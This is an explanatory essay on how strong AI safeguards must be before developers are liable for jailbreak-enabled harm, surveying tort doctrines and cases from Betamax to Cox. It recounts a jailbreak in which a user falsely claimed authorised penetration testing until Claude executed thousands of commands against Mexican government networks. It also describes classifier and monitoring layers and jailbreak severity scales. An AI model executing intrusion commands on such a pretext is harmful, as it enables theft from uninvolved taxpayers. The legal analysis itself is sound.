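# How robust AI safeguards must be before a jailbreak becomes the developer's fault

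## What safeguards and jailbreaks are, and how law assigns responsibility for misuse

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and add further checks. Any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help is a safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When a user jailbreaks a model and someone else is harmed as a result, the injured person may seek compensation from the developer. Courts have only begun to work out how strong the safeguards must be for the developer to owe nothing.

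In December 2025 an unidentified user asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help breaking into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude at first warned of malicious intent and balked at some instructions. The user kept trying, falsely claiming to be doing authorised security testing, until an approach worked. Claude then executed thousands of commands on government computers. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that published the findings, said 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and employee credentials. According to Thomson Reuters, the attacker then sought the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signatures, national identity numbers and biometric data.

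How much the attacker took is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reports that the federal tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit announced $61 million in funding alongside its research, which is a reason to treat its totals with some care. Nobody disputes the jailbreak itself, and Anthropic, which banned the accounts, confirmed that the user had probed Claude until its guardrails failed. Gambit also says the hacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT whenever Claude got stuck, but OpenAI says its tools refused.

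Suppose the records were in fact stolen, and a Mexican taxpayer later loses money to an identity thief. The taxpayer cannot sue the hacker, who has not been identified. The agencies are one possible defendant, because they had left at least 20 vulnerabilities open. Anthropic is another, and is likely to be much richer than the hacker. But a taxpayer who wants Anthropic to pay has to say what the company should have done differently, and that depends on which safeguards operate between a user's request and the model's answer.

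### The layers of protection

Most people use the strongest models as hosted services, sending requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer controls or rents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the protection around one such model, Claude Fable 5, as "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect barriers in a row. In a follow-up post, Anthropic lists these barriers as safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

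Safety training, or refusal training, teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Its weakness is that the model has only the text of the conversation to go on. A penetration tester, hired by a network's owner to attack it, types much the same commands as a criminal hacker. The difference is that the tester has authorisation, and a user can lie about having it, as the one in Mexico did.

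A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous, so it may still stop a prompt that overcomes the model's training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic relied on this point when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and the company denied that it was a real jailbreak. Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and users can trick them with unusual prompts. They also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives.

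A developer can let fewer harmful requests through by blocking more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work that both professionals and criminals do, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and benign tasks such as debugging. Its classifiers are meant to block the first two groups entirely, but they also block much of the third and some of the fourth. Anthropic made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, the company started with a very broad classifier and narrowed it later. It says the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

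Access limits restrict who may use a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Such limits depend on the developer's knowledge of its users, which can be limited. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off both models, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An approved user can also be dishonest or lose a password.

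Monitoring means reviewing past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal. It can lead to bans and better classifiers, but usually after the misuse has occurred. The Mexican campaign ran for about a month, and an outside firm made it public. Anthropic told reporters that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why the earlier model lacked them.

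Open-weight models have far less of this protection. Their parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The download includes the developer's refusal training, but users can train it away, and anyone running the model on a private machine can leave out the classifiers. The developer has no logs to monitor or accounts to ban, and it cannot recall the copies. An open-weight developer may therefore never be able to meet a legal standard written with layered, hosted systems in mind, however much care it took before release.

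### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier is meant to block only as a safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful answers in a field, so an attacker who needs help with several steps in a row can get all of it with a single technique. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and considered every reported jailbreak of the model minor.

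A developer defined these categories and applies them to its own product, and the border between minor and narrow jailbreaks moves with the safety margin. A company that blocks many harmless requests will see more "jailbreaks" that produce nothing harmful than a company that blocks few. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how safe a model is, and a court would learn very little from hearing only that users had jailbroken a model forty times.

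### Three legal routes to the developer

The suits so far are mostly American, and they rest on tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. Tort law offers three main ways to hold a developer liable when someone else misuses its model.

Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. The plaintiff must show that the user committed a wrong and then, in the usual American formulation, that the developer knew of it and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. Knowledge is the hardest of these to prove, because a developer knows in general that some users are criminals but seldom knows that a particular user is about to commit a particular crime, and a user with a jailbreak is hiding that plan. It is an open question whether a warning from the model or an alert from the monitoring system counts as the company's own knowledge.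 The rules for makers of tools come largely from patent and copyright law. They protect the seller of a staple article, meaning a product with substantial lawful uses, unless the seller actively encourages unlawful use, which is called inducement.

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove that the model is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker's control, and that the defect caused the injury. For safeguards, the relevant flaw is a design defect, which makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the harm a safer design would have prevented against its cost, and often require the plaintiff to name a feasible alternative. It is unclear whether a model counts as a product. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),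 by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, points out that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, the doctrine applies to commercial sale and distribution, so on Ramakrishnan's reading it would not cover many open-source releases or any harm done with a stolen model.

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, but it has two gaps. First, the duty of care covers physical injury broadly but economic and emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. This would probably obstruct a claim by the Mexican taxpayer, who lost money and may have suffered distress, but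 not one by a patient hurt because the same hacker had shut down a hospital. Second, the evidence of what the developer tested and knew is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will usually find enough there to reach a jury when a model has behaved outrageously, but the cost of searching lowers the value of a settlement and may deter some people from suing.

Plaintiffs can bring claims under more than one legal theory. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes three suits against OpenAI that together include claims of product liability, negligence, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide.

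### Harm to the user and harm to others

Many of the early suits concern harm to the user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide, and blamed "deliberate design choices" in ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. If that is right, one layer of safeguards detected the danger, but the conversations continued.

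A second group of plaintiffs is suing over other people's use of the model. One is Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on the place, the time and the weapon. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responds that the model gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and encouraged nothing. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), over the same shooting, names OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant alongside the company. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a motion to dismiss one of the Florida suits, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In November 2026, James Gates sued OpenAI over an alleged plan by his wife to poison him.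 Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that she allegedly framed her questions to ChatGPT as self-protection, which at least resembles a jailbreak, and that prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence.

An injured user dealt directly with the developer but also accepted its terms of use, and a court may reduce or refuse the claim if the user defeated the safeguards on purpose. A bystander has done nothing wrong and agreed to nothing, but another person's deliberate act, often a crime, comes between the developer and the injury, which makes it harder to hold the developer liable. Product liability law also fits bystanders less well, since much of it depends on what consumers expect. Most of the serious worries about jailbreaks, from stolen records to weapons, involve harm to bystanders.

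### What "robust" can mean

All three routes eventually lead to an argument about whether the safeguards were robust enough, and people in the field use "robustness" for at least four different quantities.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone uses a given jailbreak. It is easy to misread because it applies only to one technique and one set of requests. After outside researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the safeguards would block a technique that nobody has tried yet.

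Another measure is the effort or money it takes to find a jailbreak. A specialist may need months to discover a technique that a novice can then copy in a minute. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return therefore scores "discoverability" (how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique) separately from "ease of weaponization" (how much work remains once the attacker has it). Its other two scales are breadth, the number of different tasks on which the technique works, and capability gain, or uplift, the harmful ability a user gains beyond what other available tools give. Breadth is a fair measure of a safeguard, since a safeguard is stronger if each jailbreak works on only one task than if a single jailbreak works on all of them. Uplift, however, depends on what rival tools can do, so it can fall to zero without any change in the model.

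The last factor is how long a weakness takes to repair. The developer of a hosted model can retrain a classifier and deploy it for every user at once, so a weakness that lasts two days should be judged differently from one that lasts a year. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that users have already downloaded, so a weakness in those copies can last indefinitely.

A safeguard can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, and each matters to a different part of a lawsuit. If a jailbreak is easy to find, the developer will struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Slow repair matters most once somebody has reported the weakness, because the developer can no longer claim it didn't know.

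None of the four is likely to be perfect. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and notes that ordinary software always has vulnerabilities too, though they are easier to find and patch. A developer has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's conduct fits the claim. It accepts a wide safety margin that annoys its own customers, which it would hardly do if it thought it could close every gap. If it is right, a rule that treated every successful jailbreak as proof of fault would amount to a ban on releasing capable models, hosted or open, because no amount of care could satisfy it. Developers could still release models under a different policy that made them pay for the harm without treating the release as wrongful.

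## The view that a general-purpose tool leaves the misuser responsible

If no developer can make a model fully robust to jailbreaks, one could conclude that developers should not be liable for the harm jailbreakers cause. On this view, if a general-purpose tool has substantial lawful uses, the person who misuses it is responsible for the harm, not the toolmaker. American courts accept a version of this view for video recorders and internet connections, and some writers on AI policy want the law to treat models similarly.

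### Motors, telephones and a miraculous spring

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this case while campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng distinguishes technologies, which people can apply in many ways, from applications, which meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose its blenders and dialysis machines. "Safety is a property of applications", Ng writes, crediting the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He concludes that regulators should examine the blender, because nobody can tell whether it is safe by examining its motor.

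Ng also argues that preventing misuse is impossible, because nobody knows how to build a motor that can't cause harm or a model that people can't adapt to harmful ends. Users can train the refusals out of an open model, and people keep finding jailbreaks for closed ones, including one that Anthropic researchers published.

The impossibility argument works well against a law that requires a guarantee. Ng read SB 1047 as such a law, but Fortune (2024) reports that the bill the state Assembly passed that August required developers only to take "reasonable care" to avoid severe harm, such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to stop every jailbreak. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless objected to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" in *Artificial Intelligence*, and wanted the law to concentrate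 on best practices, prohibited applications and "punishing bad actors". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature passed a weaker successor the following year, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

Ng's distinction also protects fewer developers than it first seems to. A company that offers the public a finished chatbot has built an application, because it has chosen the customers, trained the model to hold a conversation and put classifiers around it. If safety belongs to applications, that company is in the position of the blender company when its chatbot helps a criminal. The developers most like a motor manufacturer are those that publish a model's parameters or sell raw access to businesses that build their own products.

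Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes a more careful argument, directed at tort law in particular. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) compares AI to railways, electricity and the telephone network, on which much of the economy depends. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody expects it to pay when a customer misuses electricity. Such technologies have so many uses that holding their providers liable for misuse would, in the limit, make them pay for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

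Courts usually confine negligence to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Ball thinks this limit works for a railway, which people can misuse in only so many ways, but not for a maker of general intelligence, because nearly everything people do involves intelligence. Ball imagines humans who are still basically apes but live under American tort law. One finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and starts selling the water. If the seller is liable for everything that anyone ever does with intelligence, Ball argues, there won't be a "cognition industry" for very long.

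Ball's other objections are practical. Injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks a person harmed by a business using Manus would find Anthropic easiest to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Victims receive about half of the money that American tort litigation awards, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A hosted model can always have stronger protection than an open-weight one, so Ball expects any liability rule would in practice make open-weight developers liable even if they had been careful.

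Ball concedes that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, OpenAI should probably face liability, because no customer misused anything. Ball also accepts that tort law almost certainly covers some harms from AI already, and that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America. Ball lists resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. But Ball objects to courts as the enforcers, and would instead shield developers that private bodies certify. In a separate essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the "liability wall" of contracts and disclaimers that has long protected software companies, and doubts that it should last much longer for AI.

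### From patents to the Betamax

The legal rule closest to Ng's motor example comes from patent law. A patent covers a whole invention, so a company that sells one component usually doesn't infringe by itself, but the buyer who assembles the machine does. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(c), the seller is also liable if it knew that the component was "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The subsection exempts staple articles suitable for substantial non-infringing use, so a seller of ordinary screws isn't liable under it even if some of them end up in infringing machines. Under section 271(b), anyone who "actively induces" infringement is liable, whatever they sell.

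The exemption stops patent owners from extending their exclusive rights beyond the invention. An owner who could sue every seller of screws would gain some control over the trade in screws.

The copyright statute contains no such provision, so the courts had to create one. In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the Supreme Court held a film company liable for showings that infringed an author's copyright, because the company's advertisements had invited them. Justice Holmes added that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not have been enough. He also wrote that "nice questions may arise" about when the seller of an ordinary article becomes an accomplice. *“Nice Questions” Unanswered*, by Post, Bridy and Sandefur, takes its title from that remark.

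Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder, was a harder case. Universal and Disney sued Sony because buyers were recording their films and programmes from television. The appeals court agreed with the studios that infringement was the recorder's main or most conspicuous use, and that it had no substantial lawful use. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

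Justice Stevens, writing for a five-to-four majority, noted that many people recorded programmes at home to watch later. The majority considered this fair use and therefore lawful, so the recorder had a substantial lawful use. Stevens then borrowed the staple-article rule from patent law. Project DisCo's *Why You Should Care About The 30th Anniversary of Betamax* quotes the test as requiring that a product "merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Because capability is enough, a court doesn't have to determine whether lawful recordings outnumber unlawful ones.

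The majority's reasons resembled those behind the patent rule. A victory for the studios would have extended their copyrights to give them "control over an article of commerce" that copyright does not protect. Stevens also found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable merely because it should have known that some customers would copy illegally. Project DisCo, a technology-industry blog, adds that the video recorder eventually created a significant new market for copyright holders. Perhaps the best historical argument for the view is that the studios misjudged the machine's value to them, and a court that trusted their judgement might have driven it off the market.

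### Cox v. Sony Music

Forty-two years later, Sony was on the other side of a copyright case, against Cox Communications. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers, some of whom were sharing music illegally. Sony Music and other copyright owners used MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal file-sharing and traces it to a particular internet connection. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement.

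According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice of infringement, suspended service after further notices, and considered termination after the thirteenth. In the period covered by the lawsuit, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to statements by Cox employees who were unwilling to act on the notices and preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

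A Virginia jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of the 10,017 works in the case. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected Sony's claim of vicarious liability, which requires a direct profit from the infringement, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee. But it upheld the claim of contributory liability. It reasoned that supplying a product to someone while knowing that the person will use it to infringe is culpable enough. It also ordered a new calculation of damages.

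On 25 March 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither applied to Cox, because it had not encouraged infringement and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the decision as part of the Court's long practice of keeping copyright law parallel to the patent statute.

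Thomas relies mainly on precedent to explain why knowledge is not enough. He cites *Kalem*, the Betamax case and *Grokster* (2005), in which the Court found that promoting file-sharing software for infringement could make its distributors liable. The copyright statute does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and Thomas was "loath to expand" a liability that courts had recognised without clear instructions from Congress. He also mentions that Cox could match an internet address to an account but could not tell which person in a household or coffee shop had used it.

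Sony argued that this reading defeated the purpose of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act protects internet providers from secondary liability if they terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and a provider that can't be liable anyway has little use for that protection. Thomas replied that the Act creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's reasoning. Earlier cases had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Cox wasn't certain that any particular person would infringe, because the notices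 identified connections rather than people. Sotomayor worried about providers who know more than Cox did. Under the majority's rule, a provider can sell a connection without liability to a customer who says that another company cut off their last one after years of piracy.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Cox majority appears to have rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects copyright owners to find it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) that an AI tool with substantial lawful uses should get the same protection as internet access,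 unless the provider markets, designs or steers it towards infringement. All three are writing about copyright, and it is hard to judge how far the principle reaches beyond it, partly because the majority said so little about its purpose. Bloomberg Law warns in *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* that the rule may be simpler to state than to apply.

### Platforms, guns and serial numbers

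The Court had already limited aiding-and-abetting liability in two cases involving violence, a harm closer to what people fear from jailbreaks. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued several social media companies under a federal anti-terrorism statute. According to Howe on the Court (2023), the family argued that the companies knew how important their platforms were to ISIS and failed to keep its content off them.

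The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes Justice Thomas's definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Running a platform that terrorists also use did not qualify, just as running an email service would not. The companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to some users, but they sorted all other content in the same way. Thomas called the companies' remaining conduct, a failure to remove ISIS, "passive nonfeasance". He feared that without such a limit, ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods.

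*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is the closer parallel because it involved product design. Mexico's government sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and delivered to drug cartels. It alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, failed to control their distributors, and made design and marketing choices that appealed to criminals. Writing for a unanimous Court, Justice Kagan accepted that Mexico had plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally and could have done more to find them, but she described this as "indifference", which does not amount to assistance (FindLaw, 2025).

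Mexico's complaints about design included military-style rifles, pistols with names such as "El Jefe", and serial numbers that criminals could remove to frustrate the police. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy the same rifles and may like the same names. She added that federal law did not require manufacturers to make serial numbers impossible to deface, and that failing to do so did not show they had "joined both mind and hand" with lawbreakers. A removable serial number is a lot like a safeguard that a determined user can get past. If a court applied this reasoning to a jailbreak, a developer that knowingly left its refusal training weak would not have aided and abetted the user's crime.

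However, Kagan was deciding whether Mexico had a case for aiding and abetting, not whether the guns were carelessly designed. Mexico's claims were mostly for negligence, but the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns. Mexico alleged aiding and abetting to fit within an exception for manufacturers that knowingly break gun-sales laws. Congress had passed the Act to halt a series of lawsuits against the industry, which suggests that it did not trust ordinary tort law to dispose of them. AI developers have no such statute, which is why Ball proposes a new form of protection. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, thought the Act reflected a choice to let the democratic process set the terms of gun control, and legislators have not made that choice for AI.

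### Whether the rule carries over to AI

A court can accept all of these decisions and still hold a developer liable. They concern secondary liability, which depends on whether the defendant took part in somebody else's wrong, while negligence concerns the defendant's own carelessness. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk does not aid and abet the thief who takes one, but a guest may still be able to sue the hotel. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, AI developers owe a duty of care to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay for physical harm or property damage if they negligently develop, store or release a system. Another Lawfare essay notes that some courts have applied product liability to social media platforms even though users' own behaviour contributed to the harm.

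The reasons behind the staple-article rule also apply only in part. The rule helps stop patent and copyright holders from extending their monopolies to other products, which isn't a concern when patients injured in a cyberattack on a hospital seek compensation. Copyright damages can also far exceed any loss, reaching $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, which makes secondary liability unusually dangerous for a company with millions of customers. A negligence plaintiff mostly recovers for the harm suffered, although that could still be an enormous sum after a major attack.

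The other reason for the rule, that fear of lawsuits may keep useful products off the market, applies fully to AI. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can account for this because it is more sensitive than other liability rules to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders, and is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. A developer has a defence in negligence if it shows how much a stricter classifier would have hindered its lawful users. The staple-article rule would never require it to produce that evidence.

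Ball's spring example can be answered in a similar way. A negligent defendant pays only for foreseeable harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The seller of the water could not have prevented most of the crimes that intelligent people later committed, so a court applying negligence properly would dismiss nearly all the claims. Ball's argument is much stronger against a rule that makes developers pay regardless of care. Against negligence, it depends on his separate worry that judges and juries without expertise will set the standard badly, and that one bad ruling could hold back the whole American industry. That could happen, but phone companies, power companies and gun manufacturers all needed their own settled rules or statutes to avoid that risk, and the public usually got something in return, such as close regulation of the phone network.

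A hosted model also differs from an internet connection. Cox carried music that other people had uploaded and could not directly control how subscribers used its service. A developer that hosts a model receives every request and can screen the answer before the user sees it. The model also produces the answer, and its role is hard to call passive in the Mexican case, where Claude executed thousands of commands against government computers.

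Defenders of the view can reply that the Betamax also made the illegal copy, after its owner pressed a button, and the Supreme Court still protected Sony. They can also reply that Cox, like an AI developer, stayed involved after the sale, since its subscribers paid every month and it could have cut any of them off. So neither the machine's role in producing the output nor the developer's continued involvement is enough to defeat the analogy. But a Betamax could only reproduce what the owner fed into it, whereas a model may supply skills that the user doesn't have. The developer's own system also accepts or refuses each request.

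Knowledge is harder to prove. Since jailbreakers hide their plans, the developer may know less about a particular crime than Cox knew about a particular connection. Even under Sotomayor's more generous approach, most developers would probably defeat an aiding-and-abetting claim. A developer might lose if its staff read an alert about an attack in progress and left the account open. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that *Taamneh* may matter less for banks, which tend to know more about their customers than social media platforms do. A developer that hosts its model knows what its users type but often not who they are, which puts it somewhere between banks and social media platforms.

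A good argument for this view is that if developers are liable for misuse they know about, they have a reason not to read conversations. Cox's rule removes that reason, since even a provider that knows about specific infringers isn't liable if it hasn't encouraged them. But the rule also removes the legal reason to act on that knowledge. Negligence avoids some of this problem because a developer can be at fault for failing to monitor at all.

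If the developer does not pay, somebody else bears the loss. A reader commenting on Ball's *Hyperdimensional* essay points out that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. If the developer was careless and the law leaves the loss with the bystander, it falls on the party who was less to blame and less able to prevent it. Supporters of the view would say that the misuser should pay, and few people disagree when the police have caught a misuser who can pay. But in Mexico nobody has identified the hacker. The copyright owners in *Cox* also complained that suing individual infringers did little good, and they lost anyway, but a record company can absorb losses it cannot recover much more easily than an injured patient can.

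### How much robustness this view requires

The strongest form of this view requires no robustness. A court applying the Betamax test would ask whether the model is capable of substantial lawful uses. A model with no safeguards, which answered every harmful request on the first attempt, would pass because it could still debug software, translate letters and explain tax forms. It would be irrelevant how hard it is to find a jailbreak or how long the developer takes to fix one.

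Safeguards could still help a developer in court. The majority in *Cox* treated the company's warnings and terminations as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. But the company did not need them to win, and Sotomayor observed that it was now free to abandon its policy. A developer could likewise cite its refusal training as evidence of good intentions, then omit that training from its next model to save money.

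Ng's and Ball's positions still leave room for a robustness standard in the law. Ng would let regulators set safety requirements for applications, which could include a chatbot that the developer itself offers to the public. Ball wants developers to work on jailbreak resistance under the supervision of specialists. But an injured bystander could not rely on such a standard to sue a developer for a customer's misuse.

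Open-weight developers would gain the most. They resemble Sony more closely than any hosted service does, because they hand over the product and cannot see what people do with it. Under this view, such a developer could publish a capable model with no refusal training without being liable for crimes people committed with it, as long as it had neither encouraged those crimes nor built the model for them.

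## The view that only encouraging or tailoring a tool for harm makes its maker responsible

Even under the staple-article rule, a seller is liable if it encourages buyers to break the law or makes a product that is good for little else. Another view of AI misuse makes these two exceptions the whole test. Under this view, a developer is responsible only if it wanted the misuse to happen, and its safeguards matter as evidence of what it wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a rule of this kind for copyright in *Cox*. It had shown how to prove such a purpose two decades earlier, in a case about file-sharing software.

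### Grokster and the Napster users

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. No central server handled the files, so neither company could see who was copying what. Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both. According to the judgment (available online from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), a statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The companies disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

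The appeals court ruled for Grokster and StreamCast. It read the Betamax decision as protecting the maker of any product with substantial lawful uses, unless the maker knew of a specific infringement while it could still act. Because of how their software worked, the companies never had that knowledge.

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this reading of the Betamax decision. Under Betamax, a court can't infer a bad purpose merely because a company sells a useful product that it knows some buyers will misuse, but it can consider other evidence of purpose. The Court held that a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, if its statements or other active steps show that object.

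Souter picked out three kinds of evidence. One was that the companies sought users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. A StreamCast executive wrote that if Napster closed, the company would be ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users". Its chief technology officer said of one launch, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news. Grokster, whose name echoed Napster's, put codes in its website to attract people searching for Napster.

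The companies had also not tried to filter out copyrighted files or otherwise reduce infringement. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it believed were monitoring its networks. The last kind of evidence was that both companies earned their money by showing advertisements to users, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter wrote that this business model would not have been enough by itself.

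A footnote puts a similar limit on the evidence about filtering, and it is probably the part of the case that matters most for AI safeguards. If a product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of an unlawful purpose, a court cannot hold the maker liable merely for failing to take steps to prevent infringement. The Court thought such a ruling would come too close to undoing the Betamax protection. A missing safeguard can therefore strengthen a case against a developer when there is other evidence of an unlawful purpose, but it is not enough on its own.

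Ordinary technical support and product updates don't show a bad purpose either, so a developer can keep improving a model after criminals have started using it. But an unpublished draft can reveal what a company wants. Some of StreamCast's advertisements were only proposals, and the copyright owners did not need to prove that its messages had reached anyone. They did have to show that users had infringed, which was easy. Seltzer notes in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that the district court later found that StreamCast had induced infringement.

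### Tools made for wrongdoing

The exception for tailored tools also began as a way to prove purpose. Judges in old patent cases reasoned that if a part used to infringe was "good for nothing else," its seller must have meant buyers to infringe. This exception will hardly ever apply to a general-purpose model, but legislatures can set a different standard when they ban a kind of tool.

American copyright law, for example, bans tools for getting around digital locks such as the encryption on a film DVD. Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201(a)(2), nobody may make or sell a product that meets any one of three tests:

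- its maker designed or produced it primarily to get around such a lock;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
- the seller, or someone working with the seller and with its knowledge, markets it for that use.

Since meeting one test is enough, a product can be illegal despite having real lawful uses. In 2004, a federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling software that copied DVDs, even though some buyers only wanted backups of discs they owned.

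The British government took a similar approach to AI models that produce child sexual abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That wording covers a criminal who retrains an open-weight model on abuse images, but not the company that published the original model for general use, even if a jailbreak could get the same images out of it. Creating such an image is a crime even when the aim is to test a safeguard, so the government later proposed an amendment to let authorised organisations check what models can produce.

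The table compares the main forms of words.

| Wording | What decides the case | Result for a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "Capable of" substantial lawful use (the Betamax decision and *Cox*) | What people could lawfully do with the product | The maker is safe, however many users misuse it, unless it encouraged them |
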